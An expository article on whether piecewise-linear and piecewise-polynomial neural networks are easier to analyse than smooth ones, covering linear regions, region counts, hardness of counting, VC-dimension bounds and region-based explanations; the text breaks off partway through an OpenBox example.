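# Piecewise-linear and piecewise-polynomial neural networks: are they easier to analyse than smooth ones?

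## What a network made of pieces is, and the argument for preferring it

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar steps. Each step happens in a unit, also called a neuron. The unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with one weight for each incoming link, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the result. Designers usually arrange the units in layers, so that each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

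A layer's weighted sums and biases together form an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Much of the literature calls such maps "linear", so a "piecewise-linear" network may include constants. Applying one affine map after another gives another affine map. As Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019) point out in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, a network of any depth would simplify to a single matrix multiplication without activation functions. The choice of activation function therefore determines what kind of function a network can be, and it also affects how much anyone can find out about the network afterwards. The activation functions in common use fall into three families.

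| Family | Curve | Value for input z |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | ReLU | max(0, z) |
| | leaky ReLU | z if positive, otherwise a small multiple of z |
| | hard tanh | z, cut off at −1 and 1 |
| | maxout | the largest of several weighted sums |
| Piecewise polynomial | squared ReLU | max(0, z)² |
| | spline | a separate low-degree polynomial between neighbouring breakpoints |
| | product of two linear maps | one weighted sum times another |
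| Smooth | tanh | (e^z − e^−z) / (e^z + e^−z) |
| | sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−z) |
| | SiLU | z · sigmoid(z) |
| | GELU | z · Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution |

*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives a useful definition of a piecewise-linear activation: a finite set of breakpoints divides the number line into intervals, and the function has the form cz + d on each one. ReLU has one breakpoint and hard tanh has two. For piecewise-polynomial activations, Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) allows a polynomial of bounded degree on each interval. Two piecewise-polynomial activations are slightly unusual. Splines are often placed on the connections between units and learned during training, and a product of two linear maps has no breakpoints because one quadratic formula covers every input.

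An activation function is piecewise polynomial if finitely many polynomial formulas cover its whole curve, which is hard to judge by eye. GELU and SiLU look like a ReLU with its corner rounded off, but they are not piecewise polynomial. Squared ReLU is, although it has no visible corner either, because its slope is continuous at zero and only its curvature jumps.

Piecewise-linear networks are older than deep learning. *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces them to a compact way of writing piecewise-linear functions from 1977, and dates their rise in deep networks to the arrival of ReLU in 2010. That rise had little to do with ease of analysis. ReLU reduces the problem of vanishing gradients in deep sigmoid networks, where the signal that training uses to adjust the early layers shrinks towards zero.

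### A network with three units

Take a network with two inputs, one layer of three ReLU units, and an output that adds the three results with weights 1, 1 and −2:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Each unit is off (outputs zero) on one side of a straight line and on (passes its sum through unchanged) on the other. The three lines are x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. Three units allow eight on/off combinations, and for each one f can be written as an affine formula without ReLUs.

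| Unit 1 (x₁) | Unit 2 (x₂) | Unit 3 (x₁ + x₂ − 1) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 |
| on | off | off | x₁ |
| off | on | off | x₂ |
| on | on | off | x₁ + x₂ |
| on | off | on | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
| off | on | on | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| on | on | on | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |
| off | off | on | never happens |

The last row is impossible because two numbers that are zero or less cannot add up to more than 1. So the lines cut the plane into seven regions, not eight. The gap widens quickly as units are added. For eight ReLU units on a plane, the trading firm Jane Street counts 37 feasible combinations out of 256.

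The activation pattern for an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. Finding the formula for an input takes one run of the network. At (0.25, 0.25) the three sums are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5, so the pattern is on, on, off, and f = x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1) the sums are 1, 1 and 1, so every unit is on, and f = 2 − x₁ − x₂. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general recipe as a product of matrices, replacing each layer of activation functions with a diagonal matrix of slopes (1 for on, 0 for off). At the first point the third unit is off, so the output weights (1, 1, −2) become (1, 1, 0). Multiplying these by the first layer's weights, whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), gives (1, 1), the coefficients of x₁ + x₂.

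In this run, the formula holds until a unit switches, so it covers the triangle where x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. In general, the inputs that share a pattern are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, so they form a polytope, a flat-sided convex shape that may extend to infinity. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that convexity holds for any piecewise-linear activation function, including leaky ReLU and hard tanh. If the activation function has several kinks, each unit contributes one boundary per kink, as *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) notes.

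A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine map. In the example the seven formulas all differ, so patterns and linear regions coincide. But ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has one pattern for positive x and another for negative x, and only one linear region, because it equals x throughout. Hanin and Rolnick point out that many patterns merge in the same way when a whole layer switches off, though for typical weights most patterns lie in different linear regions.

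In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature and traced small errors in published work to confusion between them. A claim about the number of regions is therefore ambiguous unless it states which definition it uses. One of their examples is a network with two layers of three units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation patterns, two of which occur only along a line, but three linear regions, one of which is not convex.

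### The same network with squares, and with tanh

Now replace each ReLU by its square:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁)² + ReLU(x₂)² − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)²

The units switch along the same three lines, so the seven regions stay the same and only the formulas on them change. The function g is x₁² + x₂² on the triangle and x₁² + x₂² − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² around (1, 1). Everything in the last section still holds, with a quadratic in place of each affine map.

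With tanh the picture falls apart:

h(x₁, x₂) = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) − 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h is not affine on any open patch, however small, even near the middle of a tanh curve, where it looks straight. This is because h is analytic, meaning that around every point it equals a power series. Tanh and affine maps are analytic, and sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so h is too. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (Madden and Thrampoulidis, 2023) states the identity theorem: if two analytic functions agree on any nonempty open set, they agree on the whole connected domain. If h were affine on a patch, it would therefore be affine everywhere.

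Suppose h equals some affine map on a tiny disc. By the theorem, it equals that map everywhere. But h stays between −4 and 4, and the only bounded affine maps are constants. Since h is about 1.52 at (0, 0) and approaches −1 as x₁ grows with x₂ held at 0, it is not constant, so no such disc exists. The argument also rules out a disc on which h is a polynomial, because a bounded polynomial is constant too. The same reasoning shows that any tanh network with an affine output layer is either constant or has no linear region.

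The argument above does not apply to ReLU, because ReLU is not analytic at its kink, which allows it to switch from one formula to another there. It does apply to GELU and SiLU. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that both are analytic, starting from the exponential function, and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends the reasoning layer by layer to whole transformers, the architecture behind current language models. GELU and SiLU are unbounded, so the last step above needs a different argument, but a network using them that was affine on one small patch would still be affine everywhere.

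A tanh network still has a slope at every point, and so a best affine approximation there, but that approximation is not exact on any neighbourhood of the point. The tangent plane of h at (0.25, 0.25) gives 1.10 at (0.5, 0.5), where the true value is 0.92. For f, the map x₁ + x₂ gives 1 at (0.5, 0.5), which is exactly the value of f there.

Analyticity can also be an advantage. By the identity theorem, a tanh network's behaviour on one small patch determines its behaviour everywhere, whereas a ReLU network's formula on one region hardly constrains its formulas far away.

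### What more layers do

With piecewise-linear activation functions, a network with many layers still divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is affine on each. On any one region of the first layer, the second layer's inputs are affine functions of the network's input. The weighted sum in a second-layer unit is then affine on that region too, so the unit switches along a flat boundary, which may cut the region into smaller flat-sided parts. On each part the output is again affine, and the argument repeats for every further layer. Wei and colleagues show that the same holds for convolutional layers, pooling, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and batch normalisation after training.

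In later layers, though, the boundaries can bend. If we add a second-layer unit ReLU(f − ¼) to the example, its boundary near the origin runs up along x₁ = ¼ until it meets the line x₂ = 0. The formula for f changes there, so the boundary turns and crosses the triangle along x₁ + x₂ = ¼, then turns again and leaves along x₂ = ¼. Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes" and show that, leaving aside exceptional weights, they can bend only where they meet the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives a smaller example, with two units in the first layer and one in the second. Its second-layer boundary has three straight parts, and again seven of the eight patterns occur.

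Stacking also keeps polynomial pieces polynomial, but their regions can become more complicated and their degree can grow. If the added unit is ReLU(g − ¼)², its boundary inside the triangle is x₁² + x₂² = ¼, a quarter of a circle. The region no longer has flat sides and need not be convex. Where the new unit is on, its output is the square of a quadratic, which has degree 4. As Telgarsky notes, adding polynomials does not raise the highest degree, but composing them multiplies the degrees. With squaring in each of L layers, the degree can reach 2^L, so ten layers can give degree 1,024.

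Networks can attain that bound. In *PowerNet*, Li, Tang and Yu (2019) use the identity x² = ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)² to build an exact square from two squared ReLUs. They then construct n-layer networks that represent polynomials of degree up to 2^n with no error. If the units raise the ReLU's output to the power s instead of squaring it, the maximum degree is s^n.

Polynomial pieces can have far more coefficients than affine ones. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 inputs, an affine piece with one output has 785 coefficients, however deep the network. A general polynomial of degree 4 in 784 inputs, a degree that two layers of squaring can reach, has about 16 billion. The network's weights are a far shorter description of that polynomial than its list of coefficients. The claim that each region has one simple formula is therefore true of deep polynomial networks only if "simple"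 is taken loosely.

### The argument for pieces, and its six premises

Tao and colleagues argue for piecewise-linear models in general terms, calling them "more amenable to the modelling, learning, and analysis than other nonlinear methods". Robinson and colleagues are interested in safety-critical uses such as robotic surgery, where a network's behaviour must be guaranteed. Control engineers already know how to check whether a piecewise-affine system is stable, and those methods would also apply to a network in piecewise-affine form. Wei and colleagues see the regions as an explicit link between the network's weights and the shape of its decisions. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, offer the list of regions and their affine maps as a possible path to interpretability.

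The polynomial version of the argument is that polynomial networks make it possible to study nonlinear models with algebraic geometry, the study of sets defined by polynomial equations, according to *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2019). *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) classes both ReLU and polynomial networks as semialgebraic models, which polynomial equations and inequalities can describe completely.

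Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. The description is exact: on each region the formula equals the network and does not merely approximate it.
2. Stacking layers keeps the network in the class.
3. Anyone with the weights can compute the piece for a given input.
4. The pieces are few enough to survey.
5. The pieces mean something to a person.
6. The networks people use belong to the class.

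The first three claims are theorems for piecewise-linear networks, and the three-unit example contains most of the proof. They also hold for piecewise-polynomial networks, with the reservation about degree. No definition can guarantee the other three, because they depend on how large networks are, what training does to them and which designs the industry favours.

In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) call the list of regions and maps "an unequivocally simple way to conceptualize what ReLU networks compute", but in the same paragraph they call writing the list out "wildly impractical". Tao and colleagues similarly worry that the region-by-region form needs too many parameters to be workable for complicated functions. They recommend networks because a network expresses the same function compactly, without the form that makes analysis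 easy. On the sixth premise, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* surveys 18 language models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, all of which use analytic activation functions in their feed-forward layers.

"Easier to analyse" can also mean two things, and the premises support one better than the other. A network is analysable with respect to a question if an exact procedure answers that question and finishes. It is interpretable if a person can understand what the network, or part of it, computes.

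Suppose we want to know whether f ever exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Apart from its edges, that square is covered by only two regions, each covering a triangle. An affine map on a triangle is largest at a corner, so it is enough to evaluate f at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The values are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which proves that f never exceeds 1 on the square. For the tanh version, checking corners is not enough, so an analyst has to bound its curves instead.

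Those four values also show that f computes exclusive or, since it is high when exactly one input is high. Recognising this is separate from answering the question about the maximum, because a computer could have checked the corners without anyone noticing the pattern. In a network with 784 inputs, it could produce an exact affine map that means nothing to the person reading it. Understanding does not always require pieces, either. Someone who knows that a tanh unit responds to the brightness of an image has understood something about the unit without referring to any region. The first three premises bear on whether a network is analysable, as does the fourth when a question concerns all inputs at once. Interpretability also needs the fifth premise, which the mathematics supports least.

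## Counting the regions of a ReLU network

The fourth premise of the argument that piecewise networks are easier to analyse is that they have few enough pieces to examine. The three-unit network has seven, so it is practical to read the formula for each. For larger networks, whether the premise holds depends mainly on the number of inputs. It also depends on whether we count the regions in a trained network or the maximum that any choice of weights could produce, which can be many orders of magnitude larger.

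### One layer

The lines along which the three units switch become planes if there are three inputs, and hyperplanes in general. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions, and consider what the last hyperplane adds. It is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so

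R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

The first line divides the plane into two regions. It cuts the second line into two parts, so the second line adds two regions. The first two lines cut the third into three parts, so it adds three regions, for a total of seven. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that the same step works for the bent boundaries of deep networks, although the number of parts then depends on the weights.

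With no hyperplanes there is one region, and in zero dimensions there is only ever one. From these starting values the recursion gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The proof is the rule behind Pascal's triangle, C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1) = C(n, i). The hyperplanes reach this maximum exactly when they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights almost always satisfy that condition.

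| Units | Inputs | Largest number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,051 |
| 100 | 10 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 784 (an image of 28 by 28 pixels) | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For the image, the inputs outnumber the 100 units, so the sum includes every C(100, i) and all 2¹⁰⁰ on/off combinations can occur. When the units far outnumber the inputs, the sum is close to n^d/d!. The number of inputs, d, matters so much because it is the exponent.

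Training hardly ever changes the number of regions in a one-layer network, because it moves the hyperplanes without making them parallel or coincident. Gaines and Bi trained networks with four inputs and one layer of 16 units, listed every region, and found 2,517 each time, exactly the number the formula gives.

### How depth multiplies regions

With more layers, the weights start to matter. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units, combined into

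T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

This tent-shaped function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy of the same layer gives T(T(x)), which has a complete tent on each half of the interval, because T(x) runs from 0 to 1 on the left half and from 1 back to 0 on the right. T(T(x)) therefore has four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number. With k copies there are 2^k pieces, with slopes alternating between 2^k and −2^k. Ten copies use 20 units and make 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units can make at most 21.

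Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, turn this trick into a general lower bound. They compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. A layer of n units on n₀ inputs can fold each input axis ⌊n/n₀⌋ times (the brackets mean rounding down), so that many separate boxes of input space land on top of one another. Any cut that a later layer makes in the folded stack then appears in every box. For L layers with widths n₁ to n_L, none narrower than the input, some choice of weights gives at least

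⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋^n₀ × R(n_L, n₀)

regions. With two inputs, 100 units in one layer make at most 5,051 regions. If a designer arranges the same units in ten layers of ten, each of the first nine layers multiplies the count by 5², and the last contributes R(10, 2) = 56. The product is about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. The ceiling for any arrangement of 100 ReLU units is 2¹⁰⁰, one region for each on/off pattern.

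Montúfar and colleagues observe that a sufficiently small change to such weights never removes a region, because each region has positive volume. But the change may have to be very small. If the output weights of the tent layer are 0.9 and −1.8 instead of 2 and −4, the tent peaks at 0.45, so the input to the next copy never reaches the kink at ½, and any number of stacked layers produces only two pieces. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network that computes Telgarsky's sawtooth, which has 2^n teeth and needs only 3n + 4 units. The noise removed most of the structure.

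### Random weights and trained weights

Training starts from random weights, so a natural way to study a typical network is to average the region count over random weights. Hanin and Rolnick's argument is easiest to follow with one input. A region ends where the weighted sum of some unit crosses zero, so a unit creates many regions only if its sum crosses zero many times. That requires either steep slopes, which make the sum's swings large, or a bias that puts the zero level exactly where many small swings overlap. In a stack of k tents, one unit in the last layer crosses zero 2^(k−1) times, and its sum has slopes of 2^(k−1). Standard initialisation keeps typical slopes about equal from layer to layer and draws the biases at random. Each unit, in any layer, then adds only a few breakpoints on average, so the number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units.

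Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, have since worked out where on the line the breakpoints fall. For wide layers with normally distributed weights, the breakpoints from each layer follow a Cauchy curve, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. Under the usual scaling of the weights, the curve's width grows with the square root of the layer's depth. The area under each curve is 1, so over a long enough interval a unit in any layer contributes one breakpoint on average.

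For d inputs and N units, with N at least d, Hanin and Rolnick prove in their paper on activation patterns that the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T × N)^d / d!

in any sufficiently large cube. T is a constant that depends on how steep the units' sums are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear, except through its effect on T. For the whole input space they argue, without a full proof, that the average is about N^d/d!, the same as for a single layer of N units. On average, then, the multiplication of regions that depth makes possible does not take place.

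The theorem applies to any random weights with moderate slopes and spread-out biases, but nothing guarantees that training keeps T small. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, to 95–98% accuracy on new images, and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The number of regions was very close to the number of units at the start of training. It dipped early, recovered, and never moved far from its starting value. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count stayed near N²/2 over 20 passes through the data.

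Digits may be too easy to need many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task where more regions should help. The predicted number of regions for 96 units is 96²/2 = 4,608. The measured number rose when the networks had more to memorise, but only by a small factor, and when the task became too hard the networks failed to learn it at all. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

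*Expressivity Saturation* gives more direct evidence that training does not find folded solutions. It trained three-layer ReLU networks to fit one-input functions with a known number of straight pieces, and counted a fit as successful if it was within 0.02 of the target at every point on a fine grid. For a target with 16 pieces, a capacity bound rules out only networks with fewer than five units, but the smallest network that succeeded had 144 units. No network succeeded on targets with 24 or 32 pieces, including the largest, which had 192 units.

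Gaines and Bi allow a check with more inputs, because they listed every region in the whole input space. They trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and averaged the region counts over five runs. The table compares their results for four inputs with both R(N, 4), the count for a single layer with the same total number of units, and the lower bound on the maximum number of regions from Montúfar and colleagues.

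| Layers of 16 units | Single layer with as many units | Trained networks (mean) | Maximum is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 41,449 | 42,243 | 644,352 |
| 3 | 213,053 | about 223,000 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 679,121 | about 624,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |

The trained networks' region counts match the single-layer formula to within the variation between runs, and the maximum possible count for the four-layer networks is more than 60,000 times what they have. The match is less close with five inputs, where four layers of 16 units had about 5.0 million regions and the formula gives 8.3 million. The formula fails for very narrow networks: four layers of four units had 448 regions on average, while a single layer of 16 has 2,517.

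The exponential growth with depth is therefore mostly theoretical, but the exponent d, the number of inputs, still makes the count enormous in practice. A network for MNIST images with three layers of 64 units has 192 units and 784 inputs. Because it has fewer units than inputs, the bound from Hanin and Rolnick is 2¹⁹², the same as the ceiling. With 10,000 units, the estimate N^d/d! is about 10^1,205, which is far below the ceiling of 10^3,010 but still too many regions to go through one by one.

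Listing the regions becomes difficult well before a network has 784 inputs. Gaines and Bi trained a network with 128 units to predict Californian house prices from eight inputs, and stopped listing its regions after 8 million. By the single-layer formula, it may have about 1.5 trillion.

### Where the regions lie

Most of those regions contain no data. A training set of 60,000 images can occupy at most 60,000 regions, so it might still be possible to survey only the regions near the data. It helps that regions have few neighbours. Gaines and Bi prove that, except for exceptional weights, the average number of neighbours is at most 2d, where d is the input dimension, whatever the network's width and depth. For 784-pixel images, that average is at most 1,568, few enough for a computer to check easily one by one.

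However, most inputs are close to a neighbouring region. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest boundary during training on MNIST. In networks with N units, the average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, and training and test images gave similar results. In a network with 192 units, a typical input is therefore less than 0.01 from a boundary where the formula changes, on a scale where a pixel's brightness might run from 0 to 1. The distance first grew during training and then shrank. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that networks learn general patterns first and fit individual examples later.

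Recent work shows that training also moves boundaries. Özkan and Hirsch trained networks on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, a standard set of tumour measurements with two classes, and counted how often units switched along straight segments between held-out examples. Before training, their formula predicted the counts accurately. After training, units switched less often between examples of the same class and more often between examples of different classes. These two changes partly cancel, so a total count would not have shown them.

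Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the density of region boundaries around the data instead of counting regions. Their "local complexity" is the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume in a tiny ball around a data point, averaged over the data. They add a little random noise to the biases so that the measure doesn't depend on the exact position of any one boundary. They trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images and continued training long after it fitted them. Late in training, the local complexity fell as the network became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. They also prove that, under certain conditions, low local complexity limits how steeply the output can vary near the data. They caution that the relation between local complexity and this variation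 can be more complicated during training than the bound suggests.

Gaines and Bi found a similar pattern in the shapes of regions. In their two image classifiers, for which they listed only the regions of the last layers, regions with training data were more likely than others to extend to infinity. In the house-price network, they were less likely to. Their explanation is that a classifier places its boundaries in the gaps between classes and leaves much of the data on the outside, whereas a network that predicts a number has to change slope where the data are. Regions with data also had more neighbours than average in all three networks, which Gaines and Bi could not explain.

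The memorisation experiments in *Expressivity Saturation* suggest that a network with few regions has not necessarily found a simple solution. The paper again used three layers of 32 units and random labels for random points, and counted every region that touches the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. All networks began with about 1,150 regions.

| Points to memorise | Regions after 50,000 passes through the data |
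|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

The network trained on 10,000 points had the fewest regions because it failed to draw a useful boundary between the labels. For 5,000 points, the count after 10,000 passes rose from 452 to 579 with a different initialisation and to 962 with a different training algorithm, both still below the starting level. With three inputs the effect was milder. Networks of the same size began with about 12,660 regions in a cube and, after 100 passes, had 12,209 with 10,000 points and 6,163 with 100,000.

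For the fourth premise, this means that surveying every region is realistic only when the network has a handful of input variables. For networks that take images, we can survey only the regions near particular images.

### How hard it is to count

An analyst who only wanted the number of regions might hope for a shortcut that avoids listing them. Stargalla and colleagues prove that in general there is none, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. Their theorems depend on the definition of a region. Of the six in use, two refer to the units:

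- *Activation regions* are the sets of inputs that share an activation pattern, including sets as thin as a line or a point.
- *Proper activation regions* leave out the thin ones.

The other four refer only to the function that the network computes:

- *Convex regions* are the pieces in a division of the input space into as few convex pieces as possible, fitted together face to face.
- *Open connected regions* and *closed connected regions* are the largest connected sets on which the function is one affine map, without and with their edges.
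- *Affine regions* join all full-dimensional pieces that have the same affine map, even if they do not touch.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. In the table, n is the number of inputs.

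| Task | Hidden layers | Definitions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether there is more than one region | 1 | all six | efficient method exists |
| Decide whether there is more than one region | any fixed number from 2 | the four based on the function | NP-hard |
| Count exactly | 1 | all six | #P-hard |
| Estimate to within a factor of about 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any ε between 0 and 1 | 2 | the four based on the function | NP-hard |
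| Estimate to within a factor below 2^n + 1 | any fixed number from 3 | the four based on the function | NP-hard |
| Count exactly with a moderate amount of memory, but perhaps exponential time | any | activation, proper activation and affine regions | method exists |

For one layer, the proof uses an older result that counting the regions into which a set of hyperplanes divides space is #P-hard. For two layers, Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network outputs zero everywhere except for a small bump around each assignment of values that makes the formula true. If no assignment does, the output is zero everywhere and there is only one region. Deciding whether the network has more than one region is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard.

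A third layer can give every bump exactly 2^n pieces. A formula with k solutions then produces 1 + k × 2^n open connected regions, so even a very rough estimate would be enough to tell whether k is zero. By the same construction, a small count is no easier to find than a large one, because the hard part is ruling out any bumps. It also follows that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is easy with one hidden layer but intractable in the worst case with two.

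When regions are defined by activation patterns, checking whether a network has more than one is trivial at any depth, because a second region exists whenever some first-layer unit has a nonzero weight. The NP-hardness results therefore do not cover these definitions. All these theorems concern the worst case, and networks in practice are not trained to encode logic puzzles. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether faster methods exist for trained networks, which tend to have fewer regions. Proving that a network is safe presents the same kind of difficulty.

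### Counting cells to bound the VC dimension

Counting regions is also useful in learning theory, for studying a network's VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of inputs that the network can label in every possible way when its weights can be chosen freely and a positive output means "yes" and any other output means "no". A network that fits many more examples than its VC dimension will probably do about as well on new examples from the same source. The worst-case count is the right one to use here because the definition concerns what a network could do with the best weights.

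We can also fix the inputs and let the weights vary. A single unit with two inputs has two weights and a bias, so its space of weights is three-dimensional. For each input point, the weights that give an output of exactly zero form a plane through the origin of that space. Four such planes in general position cut the space into 14 cells, because on each side of one plane the other three form seven regions, as three lines do in a plane. All weights in one cell give the four points the same labels. There are 16 ways to label four points, so the unit cannot produce two of them. If the points are the corners of a square, those two are "exclusive or" and its opposite. Three points give eight cells, one for each of the eight labellings, so the VC dimension is 3.

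For a deep ReLU network, the argument goes layer by layer. On a fixed input, each first-layer sum is linear in the weights, so the switching boundaries are again hyperplanes in the space of weights. Within a cell, each first-layer unit is either active throughout or inactive throughout on each chosen input. The second-layer sums there are polynomials of degree 2 in the weights, because second-layer weights multiply first-layer weights. Their boundaries divide the cell further, and each later layer subdivides the resulting cells in the same way. In each final cell, the output on each input is a single polynomial in the weights.

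Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that if M polynomials of degree at most D depend on W weights, and M is at least W, they make at most 2(2eMD/W)^W cells, where e is about 2.718. M is proportional to the number of inputs, m, so the number of cells grows no faster than a power of m, and the number of labellings, 2^m, eventually exceeds it.

Piecewise-linear networks have a smaller bound than piecewise-polynomial ones because the degree D grows more slowly with depth. With ReLU, the degree of the sums rises by one per layer, so it is i in layer i. With squared ReLU, it doubles and then rises by one per layer, so it is 2^i − 1. The bound on m depends on the sum of log D over all L layers. For squared ReLU, those logarithms are roughly 1, 2, 3 and so on up to L, so their sum grows like L².

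The table gives the best-known general bounds, up to constant factors, for a network with W weights and biases, L layers and U units. For piecewise-polynomial networks, the degree and the number of pieces of the activation function are fixed.

| Activation function | VC dimension is at most | Some networks reach |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | W L log W | W L log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial | W L² + W L log W | at least the piecewise-linear value, since ReLU is a special case |
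| Sigmoid or tanh | W² U² | W² |

Peter Bartlett, Nick Harvey, Christopher Liaw and Abbas Mehrabian proved the upper and lower bounds for piecewise-linear networks, which nearly match. Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir proved the piecewise-polynomial bound. For the sigmoid, Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre needed much more advanced mathematics, because the output is not a polynomial in the weights on any cell. They used limits on the number of solutions that equations with exponentials can have. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag showed that some sigmoid networks reach W².

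The wide gap for the sigmoid may be due more to the available proofs than to the networks. A very deep piecewise-linear network, with L in proportion to W, also has a VC dimension of about W². So although the limit for sigmoid networks is harder to determine, nobody has proved that they can label more inputs than ReLU networks of the same size. For large networks neither bound gives a useful guarantee, since a network with more weights than training examples will usually have a VC dimension above the number of examples.

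For some smooth activation functions, there is no limit to the number of inputs a fixed-size network can label in every possible way. The simplest example is the sine. Take the inputs 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^m, and any labels b₁ to b_m, each 0 or 1. Set a single weight w to π times the binary fraction 0.b₁b₂…b_m1. Multiplying the fraction by 2^j moves the digit b_j to just before the point, so sin(2^j w) is positive if b_j is 0 and negative if it is 1. Changing this one weight can therefore produce every labelling of the m inputs, however large m is.

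The sine goes up and down for ever, which makes this less surprising, but Sontag found an example that rises steadily from 0 to 1:

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + c x³ e^(−x²) sin x

For a small positive c it is analytic, and its graph looks like an ordinary sigmoid. Add two units with opposite weights, however, and the sigmoid parts cancel:

s(wx) + s(−wx) − 1 = 2c (wx)³ e^(−(wx)²) sin(wx)

For positive wx this has the same sign as sin(wx), so a network with two such units has infinite VC dimension. A network of fixed size whose activation function has finitely many polynomial pieces cannot have infinite VC dimension, because Warren's theorem implies that it has a finite number of cells.

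## Explaining a classifier's decision by the region it falls in

Explaining a single decision requires only the region the input falls in, so the astronomical number of regions in image networks is not an obstacle. If a bank's network turns down a loan application, the bank could in principle show the applicant the exact formula the network used. This is possible for ReLU networks because it has been proven that the formula equals the network throughout its region and that anyone with the weights can compute it. How much the formula explains depends largely on how big the region is.

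### OpenBox

LIME, a popular explanation method in the late 2010s, varies the input slightly, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. This model only approximates the network. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed OpenBox, which avoids this approximation for any network with piecewise-linear activation functions. They wanted explanations that were exact, meaning equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs.

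As an example, take the input (0.25, 0.25) and the three-unit network f with one more unit on top, so that the output is ReLU(f − ¼).

1. Run the input through the network. As before, f is 0.5 at this point, so the top unit's sum is 0.25.
2. Read off the activation pattern: on, on, off in the first layer, and on at the top.
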